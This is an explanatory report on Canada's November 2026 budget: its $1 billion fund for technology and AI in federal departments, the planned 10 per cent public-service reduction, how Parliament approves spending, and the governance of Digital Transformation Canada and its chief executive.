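# Canada's $1 billion plan for AI in the federal public service

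## What did Canada announce in November 2026?

In its annual budget, presented to the House of Commons on 5 November 2026, the Government of Canada promised $1 billion (Canadian dollars, as throughout) over five years for technology in its own departments, through a new Government Transformation Fund. It also said it was "on track" to make the federal public service 10 per cent smaller by 2029.

*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) presented the two statements as one story, reporting that the government would spend the money to adopt artificial intelligence in departments and services while it stayed on pace for the smaller workforce. In the budget passages the article quotes, the fund is for information technology projects that "improve service delivery" and "help make the public service more productive". Those passages do not tie any project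 to a job, although a reader of the article could easily conclude that software is meant to do the work of the people who leave.

The 10 per cent figure comes from a different context, a paragraph about fiscal restraint in the Government of Canada's *Cover letter by Prime Minister and Finance Minister* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney and Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne write that spending grew by more than 8 per cent a year over the last decade and has grown by less than 2 per cent since their government took office. They then cite the smaller workforce as further evidence of discipline, and say the operating budget, which covers day-to-day spending but not capital investment, will balance next year, one year ahead of schedule. They give no end date for the workforce reduction; the year 2029 comes from Pringle's report.

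The $1 billion fund is about 0.7 per cent of the $142.1 billion that BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026) reports as the budget's new spending. Bergeron's *Champagne semble suggérer que le projet de loi du budget ne réserve* (2026) describes that total more exactly, as five years of tax incentives, spending and other measures. Spread evenly over five years, the fund comes to $200 million a year, or a little under $600 for each of the 345,282 people in the public service in March 2026.

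The government is reducing its own staff while spending heavily elsewhere. Most of the new borrowing and tax measures aim to stimulate construction and other capital projects, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Liberals’ 2026 budget passes in House of Commons* (2026). Annette Ryan, the parliamentary budget officer (Parliament's independent fiscal analyst), found that federal spending commitments under Carney had risen by more than $330 billion, and she raised concerns about the borrowing ahead. She also found the government narrowly on track to meet its own fiscal targets. Her figure and the ministers' claim of restraint can both be true, since total commitments can rise while yearly growth slows.

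### The public service and the Treasury Board Secretariat

The federal public service is the national government's non-partisan staff, who keep their jobs when the governing party changes. Some pay old-age pensions and employment insurance, issue passports, decide immigration applications, collect taxes, inspect food, guard the border or run federal prisons. Others do scientific research, draft regulations or advise ministers. The provinces run most hospitals and schools, so most nurses and teachers are not federal employees. The headcount also excludes members of the armed forces and regular officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

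This range of work matters for any claim about AI and jobs, because a 10 per cent reduction does not show which kind of work shrinks. A clerk who checks thousands of similar benefit claims and an inspector who walks through a meat plant each count as one public servant.

Two central departments influence both spending and staffing. The Department of Finance prepares the budget. The Treasury Board Secretariat serves the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the government's internal management. The secretariat examines departments' spending proposals, prepares the requests for money that go to Parliament, and writes the rules on management and technology, including AI. The Treasury Board is also the legal employer in most departments, so the secretariat negotiates with the unions on its behalf. Some agencies, including the Canada Revenue Agency, are separate employers.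 For most of the government, though, the secretariat sets the terms for both running new software and eliminating positions.

### How a budget becomes spending

Canada's federal fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and officials name it by both calendar years, so 2026-27 began on 1 April 2026. The government used to present most budgets in the spring, around the start of the fiscal year. In 2025 it moved them to the autumn and put a shorter economic update in the spring. Budget 2026 therefore came seven months into 2026-27, which gives departments five months to plan for the next fiscal year.

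A budget sets out what the government intends to tax, borrow and spend. It does not itself release money, and Parliament acts on it in several steps.

The Commons first votes on a motion to approve the government's budgetary policy in general. The vote is a test of confidence, so by convention a government that loses it must resign or ask for an election. Winning keeps the government in office but does not give any department the legal right to spend money.

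A budget implementation bill contains the changes to the law that a budget requires. It usually changes taxes, but it can also amend dozens of other statutes or create new public bodies. A minister introduces it at first reading, without debate. Members debate its principle at second reading, a committee studies it clause by clause, and the House considers the committee's version before a final vote at third reading. The Senate, the appointed upper chamber, then takes the bill through similar stages. It becomes law when the Governor General, the King's representative, gives royal assent.

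Departmental spending follows a different process. Some programmes, such as old-age pensions, draw money under standing laws that need no yearly renewal, but salaries, offices and most technology projects depend on annual votes. Each year the President of the Treasury Board, the minister who chairs the committee, presents the Main Estimates, which list the money the government wants for each department in the coming fiscal year. Supplementary estimates later in the year cover needs that the Main Estimates did not. Parliament grants the money by passing appropriation acts based on these estimates. A department often also needs the Treasury Board's approval before it can draw on the funds for a new project.

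The "$1 billion over five years" for the Government Transformation Fund is planned spending. If the government pays for the fund in the ordinary way, Parliament will vote on the money each year, and a later government could reduce or cancel the remainder. Departments also regularly spend less than Parliament grants them. What they actually spend appears only in the Public Accounts, the government's audited statements, after each year ends.

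Job reductions face far fewer of these hurdles. A deputy minister, the senior public servant in a department, can leave a post empty when someone retires and can eliminate positions under existing law and union agreements, without waiting for a new Act. Departments could therefore begin to shrink well before the fund, the other part of the November announcement, paid for its first project.

### Where Budget 2026 stood by early December

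The Commons approved the budget motion on 19 November 2026 by 162 votes to 151. The result was hardly in doubt because by-elections and members changing party over the previous year had given Carney's Liberals a majority. A year earlier, they had governed as a minority. According to BNN Bloomberg, Elizabeth May, then leader of the Green Party, cast the deciding vote for Budget 2025, and four members from two other opposition parties abstained or stayed away.

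In 2026 the opposition could not block the budget. Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre attacked the scale of the borrowing and argued that it passed costs on to Canadians without making life more affordable. He was objecting to the budget as a whole. Members voted on a single motion that covered everything from grocery benefits to business tax deductions, so the result does not show what the Commons thought of the technology fund.

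On 18 November, the day before the vote, Champagne had still not introduced the implementing bill. Reporters asked him whether it would contain surprises, since such bills had included measures that were not in the budget in several recent years. Bergeron reports that Champagne first said it depended, then said the bill would reflect what was already in the budget, which is more than 500 pages long.

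The government introduced Bill C-43, the *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, within days, and Parliament had published the first-reading text by 27 November. The bill has more than 400 clauses. Its opening parts amend the laws on income tax, sales tax and excise duties. A long third part, headed "Various Measures", covers subjects including banking, stablecoins, aviation, species at risk and environmental fines. Two divisions of that part concern how the government is run. One has a single clause amending the Financial Administration Act, the basic law on how federal departments handle public money, and the other has a longer set of clauses amending the pension law for public servants.

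First reading is a bill's formal introduction, so at the end of November C-43 still faced its main debates, committee study and the Senate. The Liberal majority makes it likely to pass the Commons, but passing the bill would not by itself settle how much each department receives for technology. The government is next scheduled to show which departments are to get money, and how much, in the Main Estimates for 2027-28, due by 1 March 2027.

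Pringle reports that, as part of the plan, the government also intends to introduce a Digital Transformation Canada Act for the organisation that is to lead AI adoption across departments. That organisation had already been working for two months when the budget came out.

### From Budget 2025 to Budget 2026

The plan goes back to the previous budget. On 4 November 2025 Champagne announced an Office of Digital Transformation to lead the adoption of AI and other new technologies across government. According to Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* (2025), it was to concentrate on "made-in-Canada sovereign AI tools". "Sovereign" can refer to Canadian ownership or legal control of the AI models, the data they handle, or the computers they run on, and people differ on which of these it requires.

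The same budget included a plan to save $60 billion over five years, mainly through the Comprehensive Expenditure Review, which gives each department a target for reductions. Champagne argued that the public service had grown faster than the Canadian population and should return to a sustainable size. Departments were to find savings by restructuring their operations, merging internal services and trimming programmes. They would reduce staff through attrition, leaving posts empty when people retire or resign, and through workforce adjustment, the formal process for eliminating a position whose holder has not chosen to leave. The government planned to balance its day-to-day spending in 2028-29, and Carney and Champagne now say they will do so a year earlier.

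In June 2026 the government published AI for All, a national strategy on AI that also covers whose products the government should buy. In September it launched Digital Transformation Canada, which took on the task Budget 2025 had given to the planned office and is absorbing two existing federal technology bodies. On 5 November the government announced the $1 billion fund in Budget 2026 and reported that the staff reduction was on track.

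The government decided to shrink the public service a full year before it created the fund, and it justified the decision by the size of the workforce and the state of government finances. The reduction therefore cannot have been based on anything the fund had achieved, though it may have been based on an expectation that AI would save labour. Champagne presented the AI office and the smaller workforce in the same speech in 2025, under the heading of a more efficient government. He might have done so because he expected AI to save labour, or because he needed savings anyway and wanted them to sound modern, and the order of the announcements doesn't show which.

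The plan therefore raises two separate questions. The first is what $1 billion over five years can achieve in a government of this size, given who will control the money and how Canada's earlier technology programmes turned out. The second is whether the spending is connected to the job cuts. Departments may be able to cut a tenth of their staff because AI takes over some of the work. Or they may be making the cuts regardless, in which case the remaining staff and the public will find out later how much of the work AI can do.

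## What will the $1 billion pay for, and how much of it is for AI?

A project under the Government Transformation Fund might use AI, among other things. Pringle describes the $1 billion as money to adopt AI, but the budget passages about the fund in the same article don't set aside any share for AI. For example, a department could improve its service and staff productivity by replacing a slow payment system with a faster one that doesn't use AI.

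The AI wording seems to come from a neighbouring passage of the budget about Digital Transformation Canada. According to the passage, as quoted by Pringle, the organisation's job is to "lead the adoption of AI and other emerging technologies". The news story probably combined the organisation's purpose with the fund's money. This is understandable because the budget presented the two together, but it gives the impression that the whole $1 billion is for AI.

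A second account of the budget, *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* (Osborne, 2026), describes the fund without mentioning AI. Osborne, writing for the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank concerned with the country's economic and digital sovereignty, says only that the fund will accelerate IT projects. Both writers call those projects "transformative", so the word probably comes from the budget. It suggests a new way of delivering a service rather than routine replacement of old equipment. But it has no fixed technical meaning, and officials could apply it to a chatbot, a new pension system or a shared database.

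Digital Transformation Canada also has work besides AI. When the Prime Minister announced the organisation, its tasks included giving public servants more modern and secure tools, and using federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies test and sell new technology. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, also mentions a shared "AI and digital toolkit" for the whole public service. The fund could equally pay for that toolkit or for the databases and networks that support it.

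Similar phrases appear in unrelated parts of the budget. Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) has a passage headed "AI investment and adoption are accelerating" in its overview of the economy, and another passage in chapter 1 covers the digital transformation of the financial system. The government's own administration is covered in chapter 6, "A more efficient government".

### What would count as spending on AI?

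Even a fixed share for AI would need a rule for what counts as AI spending. For example, a department might spend $100 million replacing its benefit claims system. It might use $8 million of that for a model that extracts names, dates and amounts from scanned documents, and $20 million to clean up old records so that the model and the clerks can search them. The remaining $72 million would pay for a database, security, training and a link to the payment system.

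An official who counted only the model would report that 8 per cent of the $100 million project was for AI. Including the work on the records would raise the share to 28 per cent. A minister who called the whole project an AI-enabled claims system could truthfully count all $100 million as AI spending.

The AI's usefulness may also depend on the ordinary computing work. A model can't check a claim against a tax record if the two are in systems that don't exchange data. A department that bought an impressive model without fixing its records might therefore get very little for the money. A project with little AI in it could make a good deal of later AI possible.

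Departments can also pay for AI from their own operating budgets, for example by adding an AI assistant to office software they already rent. Federal use of AI could therefore grow quickly even if the fund spent most of its money on other things, so the fund is a poor measure of how much AI the government is adopting.

### Other federal money for AI

The government has announced several other sums for AI in the past year or so that are easy to confuse with the $1 billion. The national strategy, AI for All, is worth $2.3 billion and covers more than the government's own use of AI.

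In October the government added $500 million to its Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative. According to the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario's *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026), the money is meant to increase AI adoption and bring Canadian-made AI to market. "Adoption" here mainly means adoption by businesses. A company might use a regional grant to develop a product and later sell it to a department that pays from the Government Transformation Fund, but the grant and the purchase would be separate payments.

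Budget 2025 promised $925.6 million over five years for sovereign AI infrastructure, meaning large computing facilities under Canadian control for public and private research. Budget 2026 adds a commitment, which Osborne quotes, to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of "sovereign AI compute" through backstops and offtake agreements. A backstop is a promise to cover some of an investor's losses, and an offtake agreement is a promise to buy a facility's output in advance. The government would use both to attract private investment, so the final cost to taxpayers depends partly on whether the facilities have enough customers.

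| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Transformation Fund | November 2026 | $1 billion over five years | Technology projects in federal departments |
| AI for All | June 2026 | $2.3 billion | National AI strategy |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, expansion | October 2026 | $500 million | Business adoption and sale of Canadian AI |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | November 2025 | $925.6 million over five years | Computing for research |
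| Sovereign AI compute | November 2026 | 500 megawatts, through financial guarantees and purchase agreements | Computing for Canadian AI companies |

Adding these amounts together could count the same money twice, because governments often announce a strategy's total and then announce its parts again as each programme opens. Only the money in the first row is specifically for projects that change how departments work.

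### How much each year, and is it new money?

Departments are unlikely to spend the money evenly at $200 million a year, because officials use the first year or two to choose projects, hire people and negotiate contracts, and the large bills come later.

The fund's timing affects how much it could help with the job cuts. If "by 2029" means March 2029, the end of the 2028-29 fiscal year, departments would have spent $600 million by then if the fund began in 2026-27 and spending was the same every year. They would have spent only $200 million if it began a year later and started slowly, with $50 million in the first year and $150 million in the second. On these assumptions, between two-fifths and four-fifths of the money would arrive after the job cuts were complete. New systems also take time to build and test, so the savings would come later than the spending.

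Federal budgets usually list the cost of each measure by fiscal year in a table at the end of the chapter. Chapter 6 is where to check the yearly amounts for this fund. These tables also normally deduct any money that departments must find in their existing budgets or that the government had already set aside in earlier plans. The headline total may not show these deductions.

The deduction can be very large. Of the $925.6 million for sovereign AI infrastructure in Budget 2025, $800 million came from money the government had already set aside, so less than a seventh of the total was new. If the transformation fund also draws on earlier provisions, departments can still spend the full $1 billion, but the budget adds less than that to what the government already planned to spend. If the money instead came from departments' existing budgets, they would have to give up something else to pay for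 the new projects.

Budgets use accrual accounting, which spreads the cost of a long-lasting asset over the years in which the government uses it. If a department buys $50 million of servers at the start of the fund's fourth year and expects them to last five years, only $20 million of the cost falls within the five-year total, even though the supplier wants the full price immediately. The estimates that Parliament votes on are closer to a cash basis, which records spending when the money is paid, so their yearly amounts may not match the budget's.

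Osborne lists the fund under Digital Transformation Canada, so the new organisation will most likely manage it, but a grouping in the budget is weaker evidence than a line in the estimates. Parliament could grant the money to Digital Transformation Canada, to individual departments, or to the Treasury Board Secretariat to pass on. The Main Estimates for 2027-28 should make this clearer.

### How big is $200 million a year?

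Shared Services Canada, which runs the data centres, networks and email that many departments share, asked for $2.36 billion for 2026-27. The fund's yearly average is about 8.5 per cent of that. It is a smaller share of all federal technology spending, because departments also pay for their own software and employ their own technical staff.

A percentage of this kind can understate the fund's effect. Much of an established technology budget goes to keeping existing systems running, and officials can't easily move that money to anything new. An extra $200 million reserved for projects lets them change more than the same amount spread across the ordinary budget would.

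The fund averages about $580 a year for each public servant, roughly the price of an office AI assistant. When Microsoft began selling its Copilot assistant to large organisations in 2023, it charged US$30 a month per user, or close to $500 Canadian a year. At that price, licences for every federal employee would cost about $170 million a year and use up most of the fund. The government could negotiate a discount, and many public servants, such as border officers and prison guards, do much of their work away from a desk and may not need a licence. But the fund could not give everyone an assistant and also rebuild many of the systems that departments rely on.

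If a hundred departments and agencies shared the money equally, each would receive $2 million a year over the five years, only enough for a small team and a modest piece of software. The money could instead fund perhaps ten projects of $100 million each, but that would still leave most old systems unchanged. Canada has previously spent more than $1 billion on a single system.

The fund's average yearly cost of $200 million looks small next to the cost of staff. If a public servant costs the government $130,000 a year in salary, pension and benefits, the money would pay for about 1,500 people, or less than half of one per cent of the workforce. Projects that permanently saved that much labour would cover the fund's average yearly cost. They would have to save more than twenty times as much to replace the work of a tenth of the public service. Software can sometimes bring returns on that scale,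 because a second office can use a tool without doubling the cost of building it, but the budget total isn't enough to judge whether these projects will.

A finished system will still cost money after the five-year fund ends. It will need security updates, technical support and, if it uses a commercial AI model, a payment for each user or request. A department that has lost staff and part of its budget by then would have to find the money elsewhere or stop using the system.

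### The fellowship programme

The budget also pays for a fellowship programme to bring outside experts into government for short periods. Pringle puts the cost at $17.6 million over five years, through a scheme called the Build Canada Exchange. Osborne puts it at $21.8 million but doesn't say over what period. Both treat the programme as separate from the $1 billion.

Osborne's total of $21.8 million is $4.2 million higher than Pringle's $17.6 million, and a different number of years could explain the gap. Over five years, $17.6 million averages about $3.5 million a year. A programme that began slowly might well be spending $4.2 million a year by the end, and a sixth year at that rate would bring the total to exactly $21.8 million. That match doesn't prove the explanation is right. Osborne may instead have included a related expense that Pringle left out, or used a total from before existing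 money was deducted.

Either way, the programme is small, equal to about 2 per cent of the fund. If each fellow cost $200,000 a year, the lower figure would pay for about 18 fellows at a time over five years, and the higher figure for about 22. However, a few good engineers could influence how departments spend a much larger amount.

### How will anyone choose the projects?

Osborne calls the fund and its related measures the biggest new spending on digital systems in the budget and finds the idea promising, but objects that "we have no further details as to what might be included". The money could pay for systems that the government builds for itself with Canadian suppliers, or for more years of renting foreign software, which the government could also call digital transformation. As an example of the first, Osborne cites France, which developed a secure communication platform for its own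 public servants.

The September announcement had already included a goal of using federal purchasing to help Canadian companies. That goal partly addresses Osborne's concern about suppliers, but it does not identify any projects. Members of Parliament who voted for the budget therefore approved a general purpose and had little basis for judging whether $1 billion was too much or too little.

There is a reasonable case for announcing a fund before choosing its projects. If departments are to compete for the money, ministers can't publish the winners in advance. Early lists can also do harm, because a minister who has promised a system by a certain date will find it hard to cancel if the plan turns out to be bad. The United States uses a similar approach. Aldane reports in *US Technology Modernization Fund seeks proposals on accelerating permitting technology* that the American fund asked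 agencies for "high-impact and shovel-ready" proposals on permitting technology and AI adoption, so agencies at least knew what kinds of project it wanted. It would be fair to ask the Canadian government to be equally specific before it commits much of the money, even if nobody could expect a full list of projects on budget day.

The fund's two purposes in the budget leave officials a lot of choice about which projects to support. An online passport service might cut waiting times but need as many staff to check applications. A tool that drafts internal reports might save thousands of hours without the public noticing. If officials rank proposals by the staff time they save, the fund will become part of the effort to shrink the public service. Ranking them by how much they shorten the wait for a decision could put some projects that cut no jobs near the top.

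Speed, however, would favour AI assistants over replacing old systems. A department can introduce an assistant within months, while the old systems that cause the most trouble are often the slowest to replace. With the workforce reduction due by 2029, managers who are losing staff have good reason to ask for whatever they can install soonest.

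## Who will decide how the money is spent?

Digital Transformation Canada will probably manage the fund, but it can't turn the money into working systems on its own. Ministers on the Treasury Board approve large projects, Parliament approves the funding, and the department that asked for a system has to use it to serve the public. Rules already exist for most of these steps, but it is much less clear who will choose between competing projects.

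### What is Digital Transformation Canada?

Mark Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada on 3 September 2026. According to *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), it takes in all of Shared Services Canada. It also takes in the Canadian Digital Service, until now part of Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for employment insurance and public pensions. It will take on "selected functions" from the Treasury Board Secretariat and from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's central buyer.

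Carney did not list those functions, and the choice will affect how much the new body controls. If the secretariat's work on technology rules moves there, the new body will write the rules, have to follow them itself and sell services to departments. *Implementing AI in Government*, from the newsletter Governance Matters (2026), describes the merger as putting digital policy and money in one place, and supports it because responsibility had been scattered among too many bodies. The official wording is more limited, and the secretariat may still keep most of its policy role.

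The minister responsible is Joël Lightbound, who also oversees Public Services and Procurement Canada. The chief executive, Patrick Pichette, is a former chief financial officer of Google and reports to Lightbound. Shared Services Canada, the largest part of the new body, is losing its leader, Scott Jones, during the merger. He is leaving to head the Communications Security Establishment, the government's electronic intelligence agency.

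Carney gave the organisation three priorities: spreading shared systems across departments, giving public servants better tools, and using federal purchasing to help Canadian technology companies grow. On 30 November, Lightbound gave an example of the first priority. Morrison (2026) reports in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* that the minister wants people to be able to sign in to every federal service through one entry point, and said Canada was the only G7 country without one. Lightbound cited the auditor general's 2024 finding that federal portals had 90 different ways to sign in.

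No single department can fix that. Each would have to replace or adapt a sign-in system that works well enough for its own purposes, and most of the benefit would go to people who also use other departments' services. A central organisation could make the change worthwhile for departments by offering them money.

Pichette told a Commons committee in November that the organisation would concentrate on services with many transactions and design them around their users. That is the clearest indication so far of which projects will get funding. This approach favours taxes, benefits and passports over, say, a small research grant programme with an equally bad computer system. Pichette also wants to use AI and other digital tools to simplify work inside departments.

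The priorities will sometimes favour different purchases. Shared Services Canada has already negotiated a long-term agreement for Microsoft 365 across departments, which is shared and fairly modern, but American. Pichette told the committee that Canada was "very dependent on U.S. companies" and needed more control over its data and infrastructure. Someone will have to decide how much extra cost or inconvenience a Canadian alternative is worth.

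### What power does it have over departments?

For now, most of its power comes from Shared Services Canada. An Act of Parliament and a set of cabinet orders define which services the department provides and to whom. Shared Services Canada's *Ministerial Transition 2025* (2025), a briefing for its incoming minister, lists email, networks, data centres and employee devices. A 2024 government strategy confirmed that the department would also host all departmental applications, in a data centre or on a commercial cloud.

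A department owns the software that calculates a benefit or tracks an immigration file, even if another organization hosts it, and decides when to replace it. In 2025 the large departments still managed their own desktop computers too. In the briefing, Shared Services Canada said its main risks included departments' weak incentives to replace old infrastructure and the unequal way they share the cost. Digital Transformation Canada can therefore largely decide where a benefit system runs, but it would struggle to make an unwilling deputy minister rebuild one.

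The body that controls the fund would have some influence over departments without any new law. It could, for example, offer a department $20 million for a new claims system if the department adopts the common sign-in. Such offers would work best with departments short of money, and many will be, because they have to find savings.

The promised Digital Transformation Canada Act could go further. According to Morrison, by the end of November the government had put legislation to create the organisation into its budget implementation bill, C-43, which has passed only first reading.

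The Act would give the organisation its own basis in law, which a later government could repeal only through Parliament. Morrison mentions no new powers over departments. How much the Act changes in practice depends on whether the organisation can require departments to use shared systems or stop projects that duplicate them. Without such powers, it would have roughly the authority that Shared Services Canada has now, plus whatever influence comes with the fund.

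It isn't unusual for a new organisation like this to start work before its law passes. Cabinet can move existing staff and duties between departments by order, and it created Shared Services Canada that way in August 2011. Parliament passed the Shared Services Canada Act in June 2012, also as part of a large budget bill. Such a large bill leaves members of Parliament little time to examine the new organisation.

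### How would a project get from a proposal to a working system?

A department that wants to replace, say, a 30-year-old benefit claims system begins with a business case that sets out the problem, the options and the likely cost. Treasury Board policy already requires departments to submit large digital proposals to the secretariat for early review, and that review may be among the functions that move to the new organisation.

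The fund will also need its own rules on when departments apply, how large a project must be, and whether they have to contribute from their own budgets. Carney's September announcement covered none of this.

It is also unclear who will choose the proposals. Pichette's staff could rank them and Lightbound could approve the list, or a committee of ministers or deputy ministers could decide. If the decision were left to Digital Transformation Canada, its engineers could judge the plans better than most ministers can. But the organisation would also be a supplier to the departments it was judging. An official there might honestly prefer a proposal that runs on the organisation's own platform to a cheaper one that doesn't, and the rejected department would need someone independent to appeal to.

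Morrison reports that the five years of funding start this fiscal year, which ends on 31 March 2027. That leaves the organisation four months to settle these questions, and a proper competition could easily take longer. The first money will probably go to projects departments had already prepared, or the government will have to move it to later years.

Once a project has been chosen, the ordinary rules apply. The Treasury Board rates how well each department manages projects, and departments assess the risk of each large project. A department can approve a project whose risk falls within its rating, but the board's ministers must approve a riskier one. Parliament must then approve the money through the estimates.

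Public Services and Procurement Canada handles many large federal contracts, and Shared Services Canada buys technology for itself and others, spending $4.3 billion on goods and services in 2023-24. Trade agreements generally require open competition for contracts above certain values, and a losing bidder can complain to an independent tribunal. It isn't yet clear which of the central buyer's staff and powers will move.

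Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* that Pichette has proposed speeding up purchasing by letting an AI-focused department make buying decisions with less paperwork. The proposal was in a submission to the task force that advised on the national AI strategy. Startups have long complained that federal purchasing is too burdensome and favours large multinationals, and Hemmadi notes that earlier programmes meant to help them failed or shrank.

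Digital Transformation Canada will host the finished claims system, but the department using it will remain responsible for its own decisions about claimants. The department may also have to pay for some of the hosting. Shared Services Canada took in about $900 million in revenue in 2023-24 to offset its costs. If the system fails, the department and Digital Transformation Canada may disagree about whether the hosting or the department's software is at fault, a kind of dispute that has caused friction since the last merger.

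### What happened after the 2011 merger?

The government created Shared Services Canada to solve a similar problem. Dozens of departments ran their own email, networks and data centres, and ministers expected a single provider to do the work more cheaply and securely. Shared Services Canada took over systems from 42 departments. By its own account, most of those systems were ageing or obsolete and worked poorly with modern equipment, so staff had to keep them running while building the replacements.

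In an autumn 2015 report on shared technology services, Auditor General Michael Ferguson found that Shared Services Canada had made limited progress on its main modernisation projects and had not agreed clear standards of service with the departments that depended on it. He also found its financial practices too inconsistent to show accurately how much it was saving. That last finding is especially relevant to a fund meant to raise productivity, because a merged body can hardly prove it has saved money if nobody recorded what the separate systems cost beforehand.

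Shared Services Canada's later account is more favourable. It told the new minister in 2025 that it had lowered costs and made systems more reliable, and gave several examples:

- Buying smartphones in bulk saves $20 million a year.
- Moving Natural Resources Canada's systems out of a failing data centre in Ottawa saved more than $55 million in operating costs and prevented an average of 20 serious incidents a year.
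- Replacing the separate audit software of several organisations with one shared version should save more than $66 million over five years.

An organisation describing itself to its next minister will choose its best examples, and the last of these is only a forecast. The forecast saving also looks high, at roughly $13,000 a year for each of the little over 1,000 people who used the old audit software. Still, the examples show that merging helps when many departments need the same thing and one version can serve them all.

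Progress elsewhere was slower, with 38 of the 45 main departments using the shared email and collaboration tools fourteen years after the merger. Not all the savings from consolidation went back to the treasury, either. Shared Services Canada's budget for core services had stayed at about $1.5 billion since 2017, and it used savings to add services such as Microsoft Teams. That may have been a good use of the money, but it matters to a finance minister who expects a merger to reduce spending.

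The 2011 merger also did not cover the departments' own applications. In 2023, Auditor General Karen Hogan found that about two-thirds of the government's roughly 7,500 applications were in poor health, with problems such as outdated technology and high maintenance costs. Shared Services Canada called unhealthy applications its greatest risk. The transformation fund could help because it can pay for departments' software as well as the hardware that runs it.

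### Could the merger weaken the Canadian Digital Service?

The Canadian Digital Service is joining Shared Services Canada, which buys and runs large systems that must not fail. The digital service works quite differently. It puts designers, programmers and policy specialists in one team, builds a small version of a service, and improves it after watching people use it.

MacEachern, a former senior leader of the service, warns in GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada* that the larger body's methods could overwhelm the service. The best staff might leave, and the government would lose skills that took years to build. MacEachern, who lived through the service's earlier move from the Treasury Board Secretariat to Service Canada, argues that reorganisations distract leaders and unsettle teams for months, even when they turn out well.

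MacEachern's main example of what the team can do is COVID Alert, a phone app that told people when they had been near someone who later tested positive. Public servants built it in 45 days, and people downloaded it nearly seven million times. Those figures are evidence that the team could work quickly at a national scale, but they don't measure how many infections the app prevented. A better example for the new organisation is GC Notify, a shared tool that lets departments send emails and text messages to the public. Nearly 1,000 programmes and services use it, and it has sent more than 387 million messages.

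The service moved towards shared tools because working with one department at a time had a weakness. A government evaluation found that departments became more capable during these partnerships but had trouble keeping up the work after the team left. The service also had no authority to make anyone adopt its tools. MacEachern therefore sees a real opportunity in the merger if Pichette protects the team's way of working and gives it more reach.

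MacEachern is attached to a former workplace, but the warning is still plausible. A body responsible for the whole government's networks has good reasons to insist on a full set of approvals, but a project that needs them can't start small and change every week. An early sign of which method is being used will be whether the digital service can still release a new tool without going through the process Shared Services Canada uses for a data centre.

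### Who are the fellows, and who else do they work for?

According to Pringle, the budget's short-term fellowships, run through the Build Canada Exchange, are for technical experts, professionals and academics who will support priority projects. The Prime Minister of Canada says the programme should help permanent staff learn, among other things, how to evaluate, buy and deploy new technology.

The Canadian Digital Service tried something similar in 2017, when Jason White, a technical lead at the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, took a three-month sabbatical to help it adopt more flexible ways of developing software. MacEachern supports the idea, but says fellows should strengthen the government's lasting skills rather than replace them. Fellows can teach a team a method in three months, but that is too short to finish a large system, so permanent staff will have to work with the fellows'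 choices.

Outside interests are a bigger concern when fellows advise on purchases. For example, a fellow on leave from a software company might help write the requirements for a claims system that the company later bids to supply. Even an honest fellow could describe the problem in terms that suit a product they already know.

Which rules apply will depend partly on how the government engages the fellows. A temporary employee comes under the Treasury Board's conflict-of-interest directive, which requires public servants to report relevant outside interests within 60 days of appointment. A fellow might instead stay on the payroll of a company or university. The government already runs such exchanges through Interchange Canada, in which the home employer, the host department and the participant sign an agreement. That agreement should bar the fellow from working on any purchase that affects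 the home employer, and set out what the fellow may do with confidential information after returning.

### Is Pichette's appointment a conflict of interest?

Pichette, who now runs the organisation that is supposed to buy more Canadian AI, spent more than eight years as a partner at Inovia Capital, a Montreal venture capital firm. Pichette led the firm's investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models and already works with the federal government. In an earlier submission to the AI task force, Pichette suggested that Canada declare Cohere its "national LLM champion" and give it large contracts, and named the Canada Revenue Agency and Employment and Social Development Canada among the departments it could help.

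BetaKit's *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency* reports that, according to Inovia, Pichette had resigned from the firm and from all board seats, and any remaining interest in its funds would go into a blind trust. The trustee of a blind trust manages the assets without telling the owner what happens to them. This works well for shares that the trustee can sell the next day. But stakes in venture capital funds are hard to sell, and Pichette knows that Inovia invested in Cohere, so he may still have a good idea of what the trust holds.

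The Conflict of Interest Act provides a second safeguard. Full-time cabinet appointees must step aside from decisions in which they have a private interest, and the ethics commissioner can set up a formal screen that sends those decisions to someone else. A screen for Cohere would cover contracts the company was bidding for. It would do less about general policy, because the Act doesn't count an interest in a decision of general application as a private interest. A rule that favoured Canadian language models across the government could fall under that exception, even though Cohere would be one of the few companies able to benefit.

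Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called Pichette "the perfect person" for the job, which may make competitors doubt his impartiality. Pichette may sincerely believe that backing Cohere is good for Canada, and many people with no stake in the company agree. The best protection for the public is therefore to have someone other than Pichette compare Cohere's products with its competitors' and to publish the reasons for large awards.

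The Conservatives also call the appointment patronage. Leslyn Lewis, their critic for digital government and AI, said Pichette had donated the legal maximum to Carney's Liberal leadership campaign in early 2025. She accused Carney of creating a 13th new bureaucracy to reward Liberal insiders. Hemmadi reports that Pichette also spoke on a panel at the Liberal convention in April 2026.

Pichette does have a political connection, but it is weak evidence that Carney chose him for that reason. The legal maximum for a political donation was $1,750, a small sum for a former Google executive. When announcing the choice, Carney defended it by citing Pichette's three decades in finance and technology, including senior posts at Google and Bell Canada. Someone with that record could be a reasonable choice under any government, although a published competition would have made it easier to show that nobody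 else was better. *Governance Matters* adds that the government has not disclosed the salary range for the job. The "13th bureaucracy" consists mostly of existing organisations.

Lewis also links the fellowship to the consulting firm McKinsey, where Pichette once worked, and says the auditor general found broken rules in 90 per cent of McKinsey's $200 million in federal contracts. Hogan's 2024 audit had a less damning finding, that nine of the ten departments and agencies it examined had broken rules on at least one McKinsey contract. The audit covered consulting contracts, not fellowships, but it shows that departments can break purchasing rules even when the rules are clear.

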